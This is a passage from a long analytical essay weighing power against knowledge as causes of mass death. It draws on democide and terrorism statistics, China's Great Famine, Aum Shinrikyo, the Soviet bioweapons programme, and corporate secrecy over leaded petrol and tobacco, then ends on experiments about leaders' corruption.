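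The political scientist Barbara Harff (2017), in *The Comparative Analysis of Mass Atrocities and Genocide*, recalls complaining in the 1990s that Rummel nearly always chose death tolls close to the highest guesses. She has since grown more sympathetic, because killers seldom keep honest records and nobody can produce reliable figures for the whole world. She lowered her own estimate of the Khmer Rouge's victims from between 1.9 and 3 million to 1.2 or 1.3 million after reading a demographic study by the CIA.

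Rummel's figure of almost 40 million dead in the Soviet labour camps looks especially doubtful. In *Gulag* (2003), the historian Anne Applebaum used Soviet archives to give a total of about 2.75 million deaths in camps, labour colonies and exile settlements, though she stressed that it was incomplete. Replacing his figure with hers would cut his original world total by more than a fifth.

Errors of this size do not change the ranking of governments. In *20th Century Democide*, a chapter of his 1994 book, Rummel attributes about 1 per cent of the century's deaths from war and democide, some two million people, to murder by democracies. Even if he had overstated the killing by all other governments fourfold, they would still have murdered about twenty times as many people as democracies did.

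The 50 million colonial deaths are a bigger problem for him, because Britain and France had elected parliaments while they ruled their empires. If democracies like these were responsible for half of those deaths, the democracies' share of all democide rises from about 1 per cent to about 10. But most people in the colonies could not vote their rulers out. Their deaths suggest that a government has to answer to the people it governs, not just to voters elsewhere.

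### What Rummel measured as power

Rummel summed up his findings as "power kills, absolute power kills absolutely". In *Democracy, Power, And Democide*, Rummel tested this on 214 governments. He gave each a score from 0 to 9 for democracy and another for totalitarianism, meaning the state's control over churches, businesses, the press and private life, and combined them:

power = totalitarianism + (9 − democracy)

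This score had a correlation of 0.50 with how many of its own people a government killed, measured in powers of ten, which accounts for a quarter of the variation between governments. He then ran regressions, which estimate how strongly each factor is associated with killing when the others are held constant. The square of the power score was the best predictor, so the toll rises more and more steeply as a government approaches total control. In his fullest model, six factors, including war and rebellion, together accounted for almost three-quarters of the variation in democide.

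Half of this "power" measure is a lack of democracy, so the result cannot show that power does harm independently of whether anyone can check it. Rummel's measure of "national power", based chiefly on population, is closer to command over people and resources. Combined with deaths in war, it helped to predict how many foreigners a government killed, but it had no relation to how many of its own citizens the government killed. The power account blames unchecked power, and Rummel's evidence better supports blaming the lack of checks than the amount of power.

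His choice of governments is another weakness. He included all 141 that had committed democide, but only 73 of the 291 that had not, which he picked to represent different cultures and large changes of regime. Governments that committed democide therefore make up two-thirds of his sample but one-third of all the governments he identified. The regressions can show which features go with more killing, but not what proportion of very powerful governments commit democide.

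Harff calls power "a permissive condition, not a root cause." She points to Saudi Arabia, one of the most authoritarian states in the world, where executions number only in the hundreds, and cites Uzbekistan as a similar case. Sri Lanka, by contrast, was a democracy in 1989 and 1990, when its government sent out squads that killed between 13,000 and 30,000 suspected rebels and their supporters. Harff notes that the largest death tolls came from rulers trying to remake society according to an ideology.

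The two disagree less than this suggests, because Rummel called power a necessary cause and said something else had to trigger the killing. He could also answer that Saudi Arabia is authoritarian rather than totalitarian, since clergy and merchants keep some independence. But people often judge a government totalitarian partly by how it treats its subjects, so the score may already reflect some of the violence it is supposed to predict.

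Rummel tested his thesis with regressions, although Harff says that, as far as she knows, he never tested it. But her own test was better suited to the question of who starts killing. She looked at states that had collapsed or fallen into revolution or civil war, and found that, where other risk factors were present, autocracies were three and a half times as likely as democracies to go on to genocide or political mass murder. The type of government was one of six factors that mattered, and its effect was substantial, though much smaller than the gap between Rummel's totals for dictatorships and democracies.

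Rummel's power score did not predict the killing of foreigners. Nearly all the people democracies killed were foreigners, mostly in the bombing of cities. He argued that war creates islands of unchecked power inside a democracy, but his evidence is largely about secrecy. British officials told the House of Commons that the air force was attacking military targets when its policy was to bomb workers' homes. Members of Parliament had the authority to object but lacked the facts, so this example fits the private-information version of the knowledge account at least as well as it fits the power account.

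The closest measure of know-how in Rummel's data is the level of education, which did not account for differences in killing. But it is a poor measure, because a dictator needs only a few experts and can hire them in a country where most people cannot read. The Khmer Rouge are a better test. They persecuted educated people and emptied the cities, and still killed at the highest rate Rummel found.

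### Famine and elections

The economist Amartya Sen made a similar claim about hunger in *Development as Freedom* (1999), where he argued that no famine has ever happened in a functioning democracy. He reasoned that rulers who face elections and critical newspapers can lose office if people starve, and that a free press also keeps rulers informed. During China's famine, local officials misled the leadership about the grain supply by filing false harvest reports. Sen's explanation therefore combines unchecked power with missing information, and their effects are hard to separate because governments that censor the press usually avoid elections too.

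India is his main evidence. Two to three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, under British rule, and India has had no comparable famine since independence, despite severe harvest failures in the mid-1960s and early 1970s. India was very poor, which helps rule out the possibility that democracies escape famine only because they are rich.

Critics point to Bihar in 1966 and 1967, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, where people starved under elected governments. Far fewer died than in Bengal, and researchers disagree about how many. Excluding these cases on the grounds that a functioning democracy wouldn't let people starve would make Sen's claim true by definition. The record supports a weaker claim, that elected governments rarely let a famine kill millions of their own citizens.

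Elections do much less to prevent slow deaths. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), Sen and Jean Drèze compared death rates in India and China in ordinary years and calculated that India's higher rate led to more additional deaths every eight years or so than China's famine had caused. Counts of murder leave out these deaths, along with deaths from tobacco and lead.

### Governments and militias since 1989

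For recent decades the standard source is the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), whose nearest equivalent to democide is "one-sided violence". *UCDP One-sided Violence Codebook* (Pettersson, 2026) defines this as armed force by a government or a formally organised group that kills at least 25 civilians in a year. The definition excludes killings in custody, which would leave out most of the deaths in Soviet camps and Khmer Rouge prisons, so the drop from Rummel's millions to UCDP's thousands is partly due to the different definition.

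Our World in Data's *Millions have died in conflicts since the Cold War* (2024, updated October 2026) reports about 1.3 million deaths from one-sided violence between 1989 and 2025. Rwanda had 800,000 conflict deaths, most of them in the 1994 genocide. According to UCDP, government troops and paramilitaries systematically killed Tutsi and moderate Hutu for a hundred days. One government's campaign thus accounts for more than half of the deaths from one-sided violence in those 37 years. Many of the killers used machetes, which require no special knowledge.

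Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) reports about 76,500 deaths from one-sided violence in 2025, more than five times as many as in 2024 and the most since 1994. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict Trends*, attributes almost 5,900 of them to governments, leaving about 70,600, or 92 per cent, to everyone else. This large share seems at first to count against the power account. The increase came mainly from Sudan, where a paramilitary alliance massacred civilians after capturing the city of El Fasher.

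But a "non-state" group can be powerful. Sudan's former regime built up the alliance's main force, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), to support its own rule, and the RSF then acquired its own money and foreign connections. It commands soldiers, weapons and territory, and almost nobody can hold it to account. UCDP classes it as non-state because UCDP treats whoever controls the capital as the government. The deaths in El Fasher are therefore better evidence about unchecked power than about small groups.

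### Terrorist attacks

The groups that Joy worried about are closer to those in START's *Global Terrorism Database*, which researchers at the University of Maryland maintain. It lists more than 200,000 attacks between 1970 and 2020. An earlier owner lost the records for 1993 in an office move, and later changes in method make it risky to compare decades. Our World in Data's *Terrorism deaths* notes that the death counts include attackers as well as victims.

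In 2019, according to the University of Maryland, nearly 8,500 terrorist attacks killed about 20,300 people, or 2.4 per attack. At that rate, 200,000 attacks over half a century would have killed about 480,000 people, or 9,400 a year. Rummel's original total averages 1.9 million a year, about 200 times as many. The comparison is crude, because most of the worst state killing happened before 1970. For 2025 the figures are almost equal. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global terrorism falls to a decade low but Western fatalities surge* (2026) reports 5,582 deaths from terrorism, compared with about 5,900 civilians killed by governments under UCDP's narrow definition. The large historical gap comes from a few extremely deadly regimes, and it can almost disappear in a year without one.

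The deadliest terrorist attack was al-Qaeda's on 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people. Islamic State murdered around 1,700 captured Iraqi cadets near Tikrit in June 2014, and attackers led by Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023. Islamic State held whole cities at the time and Hamas governed Gaza. Al-Qaeda had no territory but relied on the Taliban for shelter in Afghanistan. The largest attacks by "small groups" have therefore mostly involved someone with considerable power.

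If specialist knowledge were already killing many people, we would expect to see it in deaths from chemical and biological attacks. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* found 353 chemical incidents, with 44 deaths. That total is slightly too low because it includes only seven deaths from the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed at least thirteen people. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* describes a review of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014. Only one of them, the American anthrax letters of 2001, killed anyone, and five people died. Together, these attacks account for about one in 10,000 of the estimated deaths from terrorism.

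### Heavy tails

Totals like these can mislead because a few events account for so much of them. The death tolls of wars and terrorist attacks have a heavy tail, meaning that very large ones are rare, but common enough that a single one can exceed hundreds of ordinary ones combined. Live Science's *New Database Debunks Terrorism Myths*, on an early version of the Maryland database, reported that most attacks killed nobody and that 1 per cent killed 25 or more.

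Aaron Clauset, Maxwell Young and Kristian Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, found that the sizes of deadly attacks roughly follow a power law, a mathematical term that has nothing to do with political power. The number of attacks that kill x people is proportional to

1 / x^α

where α is about 2.4. With this value, attacks that kill at least 1,000 people are about 25 times rarer than attacks that kill at least 100. In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), Clauset obtained an α of 1.53 for battle deaths in wars between states from 1823 to 2003. A tenfold increase in the size of a war makes it only about 3.4 times rarer.

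Because of this difference, most people who die in terrorist attacks die in the smaller ones, whereas most people who die in wars between states die in the very largest. If we sort attacks into bands of 10 to 100 deaths, 100 to 1,000 and so on, each band has about a twenty-fifth as many attacks as the one below, but they are ten times as deadly, so it contributes only 40 per cent as many deaths. For wars, each band contributes about three times as many deaths as the one below. A few decades without a great war are therefore weak evidence that states have become less dangerous. Clauset calculated that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be a statistically significant trend.

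The same method gives a rough idea of how deadly terrorist attacks might be with the abilities terrorists already have. In *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events*, Clauset and Ryan Woodard (2013) estimated an 11 to 35 per cent chance of at least one attack as deadly as that of 11 September occurring between 1968 and 2007. If the power law continues beyond the largest attack so far, the chance of an attack ten times as deadly, killing about 30,000 people, would be roughly 0.5 to 2 per cent over a similar period.

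That calculation assumes that future attackers will be much like past ones, so it cannot allow for the kind of threshold that Joy predicted. Past deaths cannot show how many people small groups would kill with an ability they have never had, just as no analysis of earlier bombings would have predicted Hiroshima. The tiny toll from chemical and biological terrorism is equally compatible with two explanations. Attackers may lack know-how, in which case a tool that supplied it could be very dangerous. Or they may lack materials, organisation or the wish to use such weapons, and the tool would then make less difference.

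The counts show that governments did most of the large-scale killing of the twentieth century, but they don't separate the effect of power from the effect of knowledge, because powerful states also hire experts. The Nazi state had chemists, engineers and railway planners as well as soldiers.

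## Case histories where power and knowledge come apart

Individual cases are better than death counts for separating the effects of power and knowledge, provided the actor had plenty of one and little of the other. We can then examine what kept the harm small or let it grow. A skilled bomb-maker who killed few people because he had no helpers would be evidence for the power account. A rich group that wanted to kill thousands but failed because it lacked the skill would be evidence for the knowledge account.

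### Great power and poor knowledge: China's famine

Few governments have controlled food as completely as China's did in the late 1950s. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, describe how the state took over the land, banned private trade in grain and stopped peasants from moving, so that villagers could eat only what their collective gave them. Between 16.5 and 45 million people died from 1959 to 1961. *China's Great Leap Forward* puts the toll at about one person in twenty.

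The Great Leap Forward was Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialise China within a few years, and it relied on several false beliefs about farming. Fourie's *What was the Great Leap Forward?* traces two of them to Soviet advisers: that seeds of the same type do not compete, so farmers should sow them closer together, and that much deeper ploughing would raise yields. The first idea came from the Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko. By 1935 his earlier method of treating seeds before sowing had proved laborious and sometimes harmful, according to *Lysenkoism Against Genetics*. Lysenko blamed enemies, which appealed to Stalin, and openly accused the geneticists Vavilov and Karpechenko, who both later died. His theories survived their failures partly because Stalin's government removed the people best able to refute them.

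Mao's campaign against sparrows was a home-grown mistake, and economists have estimated the harm it did. Frank, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Campaigning for Extinction*, recount that farmers complained to Mao in 1955 about sparrows eating grain, and he put the birds on a list of four pests to be wiped out. The biologist Zhu Xi warned him that sparrows also eat insects. Zhu pointed out that Frederick the Great had tried to get rid of sparrows in Prussia in 1744 and had to import new ones when pests multiplied. Mao went ahead anyway, and people killed about two billion sparrows in two years.

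Nobody had counted the sparrows in each county, so Frank and colleagues used maps of how well each county's habitat suited sparrows. Before the campaign, suitability had no relation to harvests. Afterwards, an increase of one standard deviation in suitability went with a 5.3 per cent larger fall in rice yields and an 8.7 per cent larger fall in wheat yields. Sweet potatoes, which grow underground and are less exposed to locusts, did comparatively well in the same counties. The government had expected the campaign to help and raised the grain quotas of the counties that lost the most birds. Frank and colleagues estimate that the campaign caused about a fifth of the national fall in crop yields and nearly two million deaths.

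China had the relevant knowledge, but Zhu could not stop Mao. By November 1959, when the Academy of Sciences sent Mao a detailed report on the sparrows' diet, insects had stripped the trees in many cities. Mao took four months to call off the killing, and by then hardly any sparrows were left.

### False harvests and fixed quotas

Mao's government was also badly wrong about how much grain there was. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016), a preliminary draft, describes how local officials competed to announce record harvests. The announced record for rice rose from about 24 tonnes a hectare in July 1958 to about 450 in September. A very good modern field yields about ten. All 22 provinces with figures exaggerated their 1958 output, by between 13 per cent (Jilin) and 308 per cent (Shandong).

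Leaders in Beijing knew that some of this was invented. Even after allowing for exaggeration, the vice-premier in charge of agriculture guaranteed Mao a harvest of at least 375 million tons. The real figure was about 200 million. Mao, worried about what to do with the surplus, proposed sowing less land, and the area planted with grain fell by nearly a tenth in 1959. China exported 4.16 million tons of grain that year, more than in any other year of the 1950s or 1960s.

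Even so, Meng and colleagues calculate that the countryside as a whole had enough to eat. After the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, villagers had an average of 2,329 calories a day and needed 804 to stay alive. If that is right, millions starved because the remaining food was in the wrong places. More people also died in the regions that grew more food per head.

According to Meng and colleagues, the famine arose partly because the government set each region's grain quota in advance, based on harvests from two or more years earlier, and took a larger share from productive regions. Suppose that region A normally grows 250 tons of grain, region B grows 170 and a city grows none, and that each needs 100 tons to live. The government takes 106 tons from A and 29 from B for the city. In a normal year, all three have more than they need. Then the harvest falls by a fifth, to 200 tons in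 A and 136 in B, but the quotas stay the same. B keeps 107 tons and the city gets 135, but A, the most productive region, is left with 94. People in A starve, even though the three places together have 336 tons and need only 300. Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism accounts for 32 to 43 per cent of the famine deaths.

There may have been less food to spare than they think. In the county records He and Wu (2025) collected for *The Shadow Cost of State Violence*, the grain left after procurement averaged less than 165 kilograms per person a year during the famine, or about 1,600 calories a day. Few people could do farm work for long on 804 calories a day, so there was even less to spare. The quotas would still have shifted deaths towards the productive regions, but a food shortage would explain more of the total.

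### Did power cause the ignorance?

The central government could not see the famine directly, and it had closed the markets whose prices would have revealed it. Some of its ignorance came from poverty. Roads were bad, many villages had no telephone, and officials often needed over a year to establish the size of a harvest. Mao made this worse by purging many statisticians in the Anti-rightist Campaign of 1957 and by cutting meetings of the Standing Committee, the small group that made nearly all the decisions, from two a week to six a year.

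Fan and colleagues looked for signs of who knew about the famine by comparing two kinds of decision. The central government decided how much grain left each province, while provincial officials decided how much of the grain they collected to sell back to hungry villages. Provincial officials were already selling more back to the worst-hit areas in 1959, but the central government did not favour the worst-hit provinces until 1961. Provincial officials therefore seem to have known about the famine two years before the central government acted on it.

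This method cannot distinguish a leader who did not know from one who knew and did nothing. Fan and colleagues think Mao did not know how bad things were, because peasants were his political base and he changed course once reliable news arrived. In late 1960 he asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw, which suggests that he no longer trusted his colleagues. But a few local officials did report shortages in 1959, and the central leadership told them to find solutions themselves. That summer, Mao purged the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, after he criticised the Great Leap, which made it dangerous for others to tell Mao about problems.

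The two groups of economists disagree about why the quotas did not adjust. Meng and colleagues blame the system's design. Fixed quotas helped Beijing because villages could not reduce what they owed by hiding part of their harvest. Fan and colleagues reply that the system had adjusted before. After floods in 1954, Hubei's quota fell from 1.95 million tons to 1.5 million. Across provinces, procurement followed the harvest in every year from 1954 to 1962 except 1959 and 1960. Ignorance therefore explains those two years better than inflexible quotas do, although even in 1954 relief was out of proportion to what each region had lost.

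He and Wu tested whether fear produced the false reports. They counted the victims of the 1957 purge in about 1,400 counties and found that officials in harder-hit counties were more likely to exaggerate harvests afterwards, and exaggerated them by more. A county with 226 victims was 11 percentage points more likely than one with 55 to be left with too little grain, and its death rate during the famine was about 8 per cent higher. Counties with different numbers of victims had shown similar trends before the purge. The purge did not seem to cause these effects by replacing county leaders with fanatics.

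An 8 per cent increase is modest for a famine that more than doubled the death rate in 1960. But a comparison between counties would miss any fear that officials everywhere shared, and every official in China knew what had happened to Peng. Ambition may also have mattered. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, blamed officials' hopes of promotion, but the journal later issued an expression of concern about errors in the article, and the original data are unavailable. Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, tested the idea again and found that procurement differed sharply between provincial leaders who had narrowly gained full membership of the Party's Central Committee and those who had narrowly missed it.

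Punishing bad news therefore explains much of the ignorance, though probably not all of it. The case also shows a flaw in the earlier formulas, which assume that a lack of know-how limits harm. That is true of someone trying to build a weapon, but for a ruler trying to grow food, ignorance causes the harm. Power determines how many people are affected, since a farmer with the same mistaken belief in close planting could ruin only one field.

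### Expertise with little power

Theodore Kaczynski had a doctorate in mathematics and lived in a Montana cabin without electricity or running water. Between 1978 and 1995 he posted or planted 16 bombs, which killed three people and injured 23. Amodei uses him as an example of how hard it is to catch intelligent attackers, since he evaded the FBI for nearly twenty years. His case is weaker evidence about expertise, because his mathematics didn't help him make bombs. The toll stayed low because he worked alone and aimed mostly at individuals. His brother eventually recognised his writing style in a manifesto that *The Washington Post* had printed.

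The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who had studied anthrax for decades at a US Army laboratory, sent them alone. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence could not by itself prove where the spores had come from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had as much relevant skill as almost anyone alive.

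Lack of skill probably doesn't explain the low toll, which may owe more to Ivins's aims. Some of the letters told the reader to take penicillin, which suggests that he was not trying to kill as many people as possible, and investigators suspected that he wanted to revive interest in an anthrax vaccine he had worked on. Ivins commanded nobody, but he had access to a government laboratory and did not have to find or pay for what he needed, so the case is less reassuring about insiders than about experts in general.

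The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had the motive that Ivins may have lacked. According to Nielsen, it attracted more than 10,000 recruits between 1987 and the mid-1990s, many of them educated and some with scientific training. Its leaders predicted the apocalypse, then set out to cause it after a humiliating attempt to enter politics in 1990. The cult had money, land and buildings, and bought a sheep station in Australia to look for uranium. It had little power compared with a state, but far more than Kaczynski had.

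Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons killed nobody, as far as anyone knows. Amodei notes that Seiichi Endo, who had trained in virology at Kyoto University, tried and failed to produce anthrax and Ebola weapons. (He calls Endo the cult's leader, but that was Shoko Asahara.) The cult's attacks with sarin, a chemical weapon, killed about 22 people and injured thousands in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

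Nielsen quotes the historian Charles Townshend, who wrote that police found enough sarin to kill over four million people. Such figures assume that every lethal dose reaches a different person, and delivery was one of Aum's weaknesses. *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study by Richard Danzig and colleagues based partly on interviews with imprisoned members, also found that police pressure had disrupted the group's work. The Tokyo attack was a hurried attempt to prevent a police raid.

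Danzig and colleagues concluded that the cult's strict hierarchy helped it start and fund these projects but distorted its judgement of how well they were going. Asahara had the same problem as Mao on a much smaller scale, but here the leaders' ignorance saved lives because they were trying to kill people.

Of these three cases, Aum most strongly supports the knowledge account. It had the will and the money, but in biology it seems to have lacked practical skill, much of it probably tacit. Better advice might have made it far more dangerous. Kaczynski and Ivins are less informative because neither clearly tried to kill thousands and failed.

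### Power and expertise together: the Soviet biological programme

The Soviet biological weapons programme had both power and knowledge but did not cause a catastrophe, which suggests that the two together are not enough to produce one. It had scientists, factories, test sites and the protection of a superpower. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of its civilian branch who moved to the United States in 1992, said the programme had employed some 60,000 people. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and then secretly expanded its work on them.

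The Soviet biological weapons programme's worst known accident happened in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the security police removed hospital records. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), by Matthew Meselson and colleagues, showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Thirteen years of secrecy had kept the people of Sverdlovsk from learning what killed their neighbours, and other governments from proving that the Soviet Union had broken the Biological Weapons Convention.

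The Soviet Union had enough power and know-how to use its biological weapons in a war, but it did not use them. Much of the archive is still closed, so the reasons are partly guesswork. The most likely targets were nuclear powers and their allies, which could retaliate. An epidemic might have spread back across the border, and an attack would have exposed the Soviet breach of the treaty banning these weapons. Soviet leaders also had nuclear weapons, which were faster and more predictable.

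Japan's conduct in the 1930s and 1940s suggests that fear of retaliation matters. The Japanese army had a smaller and cruder biological weapons programme than the Soviet Union's, but it used its weapons against Chinese towns that could not retaliate in kind. Historians dispute the number of deaths but not the attacks. On this evidence, a strong rival restrained the Soviet Union more than its own good judgement did, which fits the power account's emphasis on checks. This is less comforting because the check depended on a rival that could threaten comparable destruction.

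While the Soviet state was strong, it kept the programme's know-how under its control. When the state collapsed, thousands of scientists with dangerous know-how suddenly had little or no pay, and Western governments funded civilian research to keep them from selling their skills abroad.

### Private information: leaded petrol

Companies often have private information about their own products. Nielsen lists leaded petrol among the technologies whose problems societies found hard to deal with as they arose. General Motors researchers discovered in 1921 that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. In March 1922 Pierre du Pont, the chairman of General Motors, wrote to his brother Irénée that it was "very poisonous if absorbed through the skin" (quoted in Jamie Kitman, *The Secret History of Lead*, 2000). The companies sold the additive under the name Ethyl, which did not mention lead.

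The danger to workers soon became public. In October 1924 five men at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey became delirious and died, and newspapers covered the story for weeks. One company official suggested that the men had gone insane from working too hard. Several cities and states banned leaded gasoline, and the makers suspended sales. At a public conference in 1925, independent scientists warned about slow poisoning from exhaust fumes. A government committee then found no good grounds for a ban but asked for further research at public expense.

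The leaded gasoline industry paid for the research on lead's health effects. Robert Kehoe, the leading authority for about four decades, ran a laboratory that depended on companies that made or sold the lead additive. He held that lead in the body was natural and harmless below a certain level. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson calculated that typical Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount. The companies had used their money to decide which questions scientists would study, so they remained ignorant of much of the harm along with everybody else. As far as the known documents show, they had not hidden proof that Kehoe was wrong.

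Political influence mattered more once independent evidence existed. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s. Carmakers' interests helped, because lead ruins catalytic converters. Other countries kept using leaded petrol for decades, and Algeria was the last to stop selling it for cars, in 2021. The dangers were public knowledge by 2010, when Innospec, the main remaining manufacturer of the lead additive, pleaded guilty to bribery that had helped it sell the additive in Indonesia and Iraq.

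There is no agreed death toll from leaded petrol. The UN Environment Programme says that ending its use prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. At that rate, 14 years of delay worldwide would cause as many deaths as the lowest estimate for China's famine. But the 1.2 million figure comes from a model, and estimates of the harm from lead vary widely. In *Global Health Burden and Cost of Lead Exposure in Children and Adults* (2023), Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana attributed 5.5 million deaths from heart disease and strokes in 2019 to lead from all sources, about six times the toll in the Global Burden of Disease study for the same year.

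### Private information: tobacco

British and American researchers published strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer in 1950, so tobacco companies had less to hide than people often suppose. But the public did not know that the companies' own scientists found this evidence persuasive. In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, reviewed the research for the company and concluded that it tended to confirm the link. Eleven months later the major companies ran advertisements in over 400 newspapers telling smokers that there was no proof.

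The tobacco companies kept a more useful secret about nicotine. In 1963 the chief lawyer of Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that the company was selling "an addictive drug". The US Surgeon General did not formally declare nicotine addictive until 1988, and in 1994 the heads of seven companies told Congress they believed nicotine was not addictive. Leaks and lawsuits in the 1990s made millions of pages of internal documents public. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public.

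The World Health Organization estimates that tobacco killed 100 million people in the twentieth century and now kills more than seven million a year. These totals are comparable with Rummel's count of murder by governments, but corporate deceit did not cause all of these deaths, since many people would have smoked even if the companies had been honest. Nobody knows with any precision how many deaths honesty would have prevented.

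The Surgeon General's report of January 1964 put the cancer risk from smoking on front pages across the country, but 42 per cent of American adults smoked in 1965 and about 25 per cent still did in 1990. This suggests that secrecy about cancer was not the main thing keeping people smoking. The Surgeon General's office calculated in 2014 that smoking had killed more than 20 million Americans since the 1964 report. Congress meanwhile left tobacco out of the main product-safety laws and did not let the Food and Drug Administration regulate cigarettes until 2009.

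Political influence probably did more than secrecy to prolong the harm from tobacco, at least after 1964, but there are two reasons to doubt this. Many of the smokers who died later had started before 1964, without knowing how hard it would be to stop, and for them the companies' secrecy about nicotine may have been decisive. Lobbying and deceit also supported each other, because a senator could more easily oppose a cigarette tax while the companies were paying scientists to say that it was still unclear whether smoking was harmful.

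Power and knowledge contributed more equally to the harm from leaded petrol. Industry control of research delayed action for about forty years, and influence over governments delayed it for about another forty in the slowest countries. Both delays required money and access, which most people with a secret do not have.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Power | Relevant knowledge | Deaths | What limited or prolonged the harm |
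|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's famine | Very great | Poor at the centre | 16.5 to 45 million | Officials feared to report failure, and nobody could overrule Mao |
| Kaczynski | Very little | Modest | 3 | He worked alone and aimed at individuals |
| Anthrax letters | Little, but access to an army laboratory | Very great | 5 | Probably the attacker's aims |
| Aum Shinrikyo | Moderate | Fair in chemistry, poor in biology | About 22 from sarin | Lack of practical skill, and the police |
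| Soviet biological weapons | Very great | Very great | At least 66 in the 1979 accident | Probably fear of retaliation, and better alternatives |
| Leaded petrol | Great | Great about the additive, poor about slow poisoning | No agreed total | Control of research, then political influence |
| Tobacco | Great | Great and partly secret | About 100 million in the twentieth century | Addiction, deceit and political influence |

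Powerful actors caused all the largest tolls, but this is partly a result of how the cases were chosen. Case histories tend to cover famous disasters, so they leave out powerful governments that held false beliefs and harmed nobody, as well as virologists who never considered murder. Seven cases chosen for their outcomes can show how power and knowledge combine, but not how often they lead to disaster. There is also no case of an amateur who obtained expert biological skills from a machine, the scenario that most worries Amodei.

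Hindsight makes the ignorance look more obvious than it was. Zhu Xi was right about sparrows, but other eminent scientists told Mao what he wanted to hear. In June 1958 Qian Xuesen, who led China's missile research, wrote in a national newspaper that sunlight could in principle support grain yields about twenty times the records of the day. Even a ruler who sincerely wanted expert advice would have had to choose between Zhu and Qian, which is the difficulty Wentworth described. Mao's fault was making welcome advice much safer to give than unwelcome advice.

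The records may also be biased, because powerful people can arrange for others to take the blame. *Power Buys You Distance From The Crime*, an essay on LessWrong, compares blame to tax. People want the rich to pay the most tax and the powerful to take the most blame, but wealth makes tax easier to avoid, and power does the same for blame. A shoe company can benefit from slave labour without ordering anyone to use it. The company demands low prices from a supplier, who hires another supplier, and eventually a factory owner several steps away locks workers in. The company's executive gains more from the arrangement than the factory owner does and has more power to change it, but knows less about it. The essay quotes *Moral Mazes*, a study of corporate managers, on how superiors avoid "guilty knowledge" by leaving the details to subordinates.

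China's leaders did much the same after the famine. According to Meng and colleagues, the government blamed bad weather and corrupt officials, and let peasants punish their local leaders. A historian working from local records would find plenty of evidence against those officials, who had lied about harvests and taken the grain, but very little about Mao, who had made it dangerous to report honestly.

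Powerful people do not always benefit from being distant from what their subordinates do. The essay originally included Wells Fargo, the American bank whose staff opened millions of unauthorised accounts to meet sales targets, as a case of executives profiting from fraud they had not ordered. A reader pointed out that the bank had made only about $2 million from the fraud over five years and paid a fine of $185 million. Its executives had received false signs of growth, much as Mao received false reports of a record harvest.

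Another critic of the essay objected that asking whom to blame starts a fight over status and makes people reason badly. He preferred to ask what incentives the blame would create. That question is useful for judging these cases because excusing a leader for not knowing gives the next leader a reason to punish whoever brings bad news.

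## Experiments on people given power or private information

Experimenters can study the effects of power and private information on a small scale by giving some people more of either than others and comparing what they do. If the advantage is assigned at random, the groups should otherwise be alike, so any large difference in behaviour probably comes from the advantage. Historical cases don't allow this comparison, because nobody can observe how the Great Leap Forward would have gone if Mao had had less power, or whether smokers would have bought cigarettes after reading the tobacco companies' files.

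### Leaders with more followers

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, had business students at a Swiss university divide real money. In the first study, they randomly made 162 of 478 students leaders. The others were followers, who had to accept their leader's decision. By default, a leader with one follower got 220 points and the follower got 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take 50 extra points, which cost the follower 60. Some leaders had three followers, and some had a fourth option, which gave them 150 extra points and cost their followers 180 in total.

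An estimated 39 per cent of leaders with one follower and no fourth option enriched themselves at the group's expense. The figure was 61 per cent with three followers, 59 per cent with the fourth option and 78 per cent with both.

These leaders' characters may not have changed. A leader with three followers divided the loss among them, so each lost only 20 points when the leader took 50, which may have felt less harmful. The fourth option paid three times as much as the third, so it may have tempted people who would have resisted a smaller sum. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge that dividing the losses is a problem, but point out that officials who steal from taxpayers also take only a little from each.

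In the second study, before anyone knew who would lead, the students voted on what a responsible leader should do. Only 3 per cent chose the selfish option, and the experimenters announced the result. The 168 leaders then made 15 decisions each. After five decisions, a random 72 of them got two more followers, and after ten they also got the fourth option. Among leaders who had not voted for the selfish option, 47 per cent of those with less power never chose it in the last ten rounds, compared with 19 per cent of those with more power. Leaders who scored high on a personality test for honesty started out less selfish, but power affected them too. The effect of power appeared in leaders with low testosterone but was stronger in those with high testosterone.

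No leader in either study risked punishment or faced any other check, yet the amount of power still mattered. Rummel's data on governments suggested that a lack of checks mattered more than the amount of power.

### Does power change people or attract the wrong ones?

Surveys of real managers cannot show whether power makes people dishonest. If managers are less honest than their staff, the job may have changed them, or dishonest people may have been more eager to get it. In *Cheating at the Top*, Kim and Guinote (2021) tried to separate these explanations by measuring dominance, a tendency to get one's way by being forceful.

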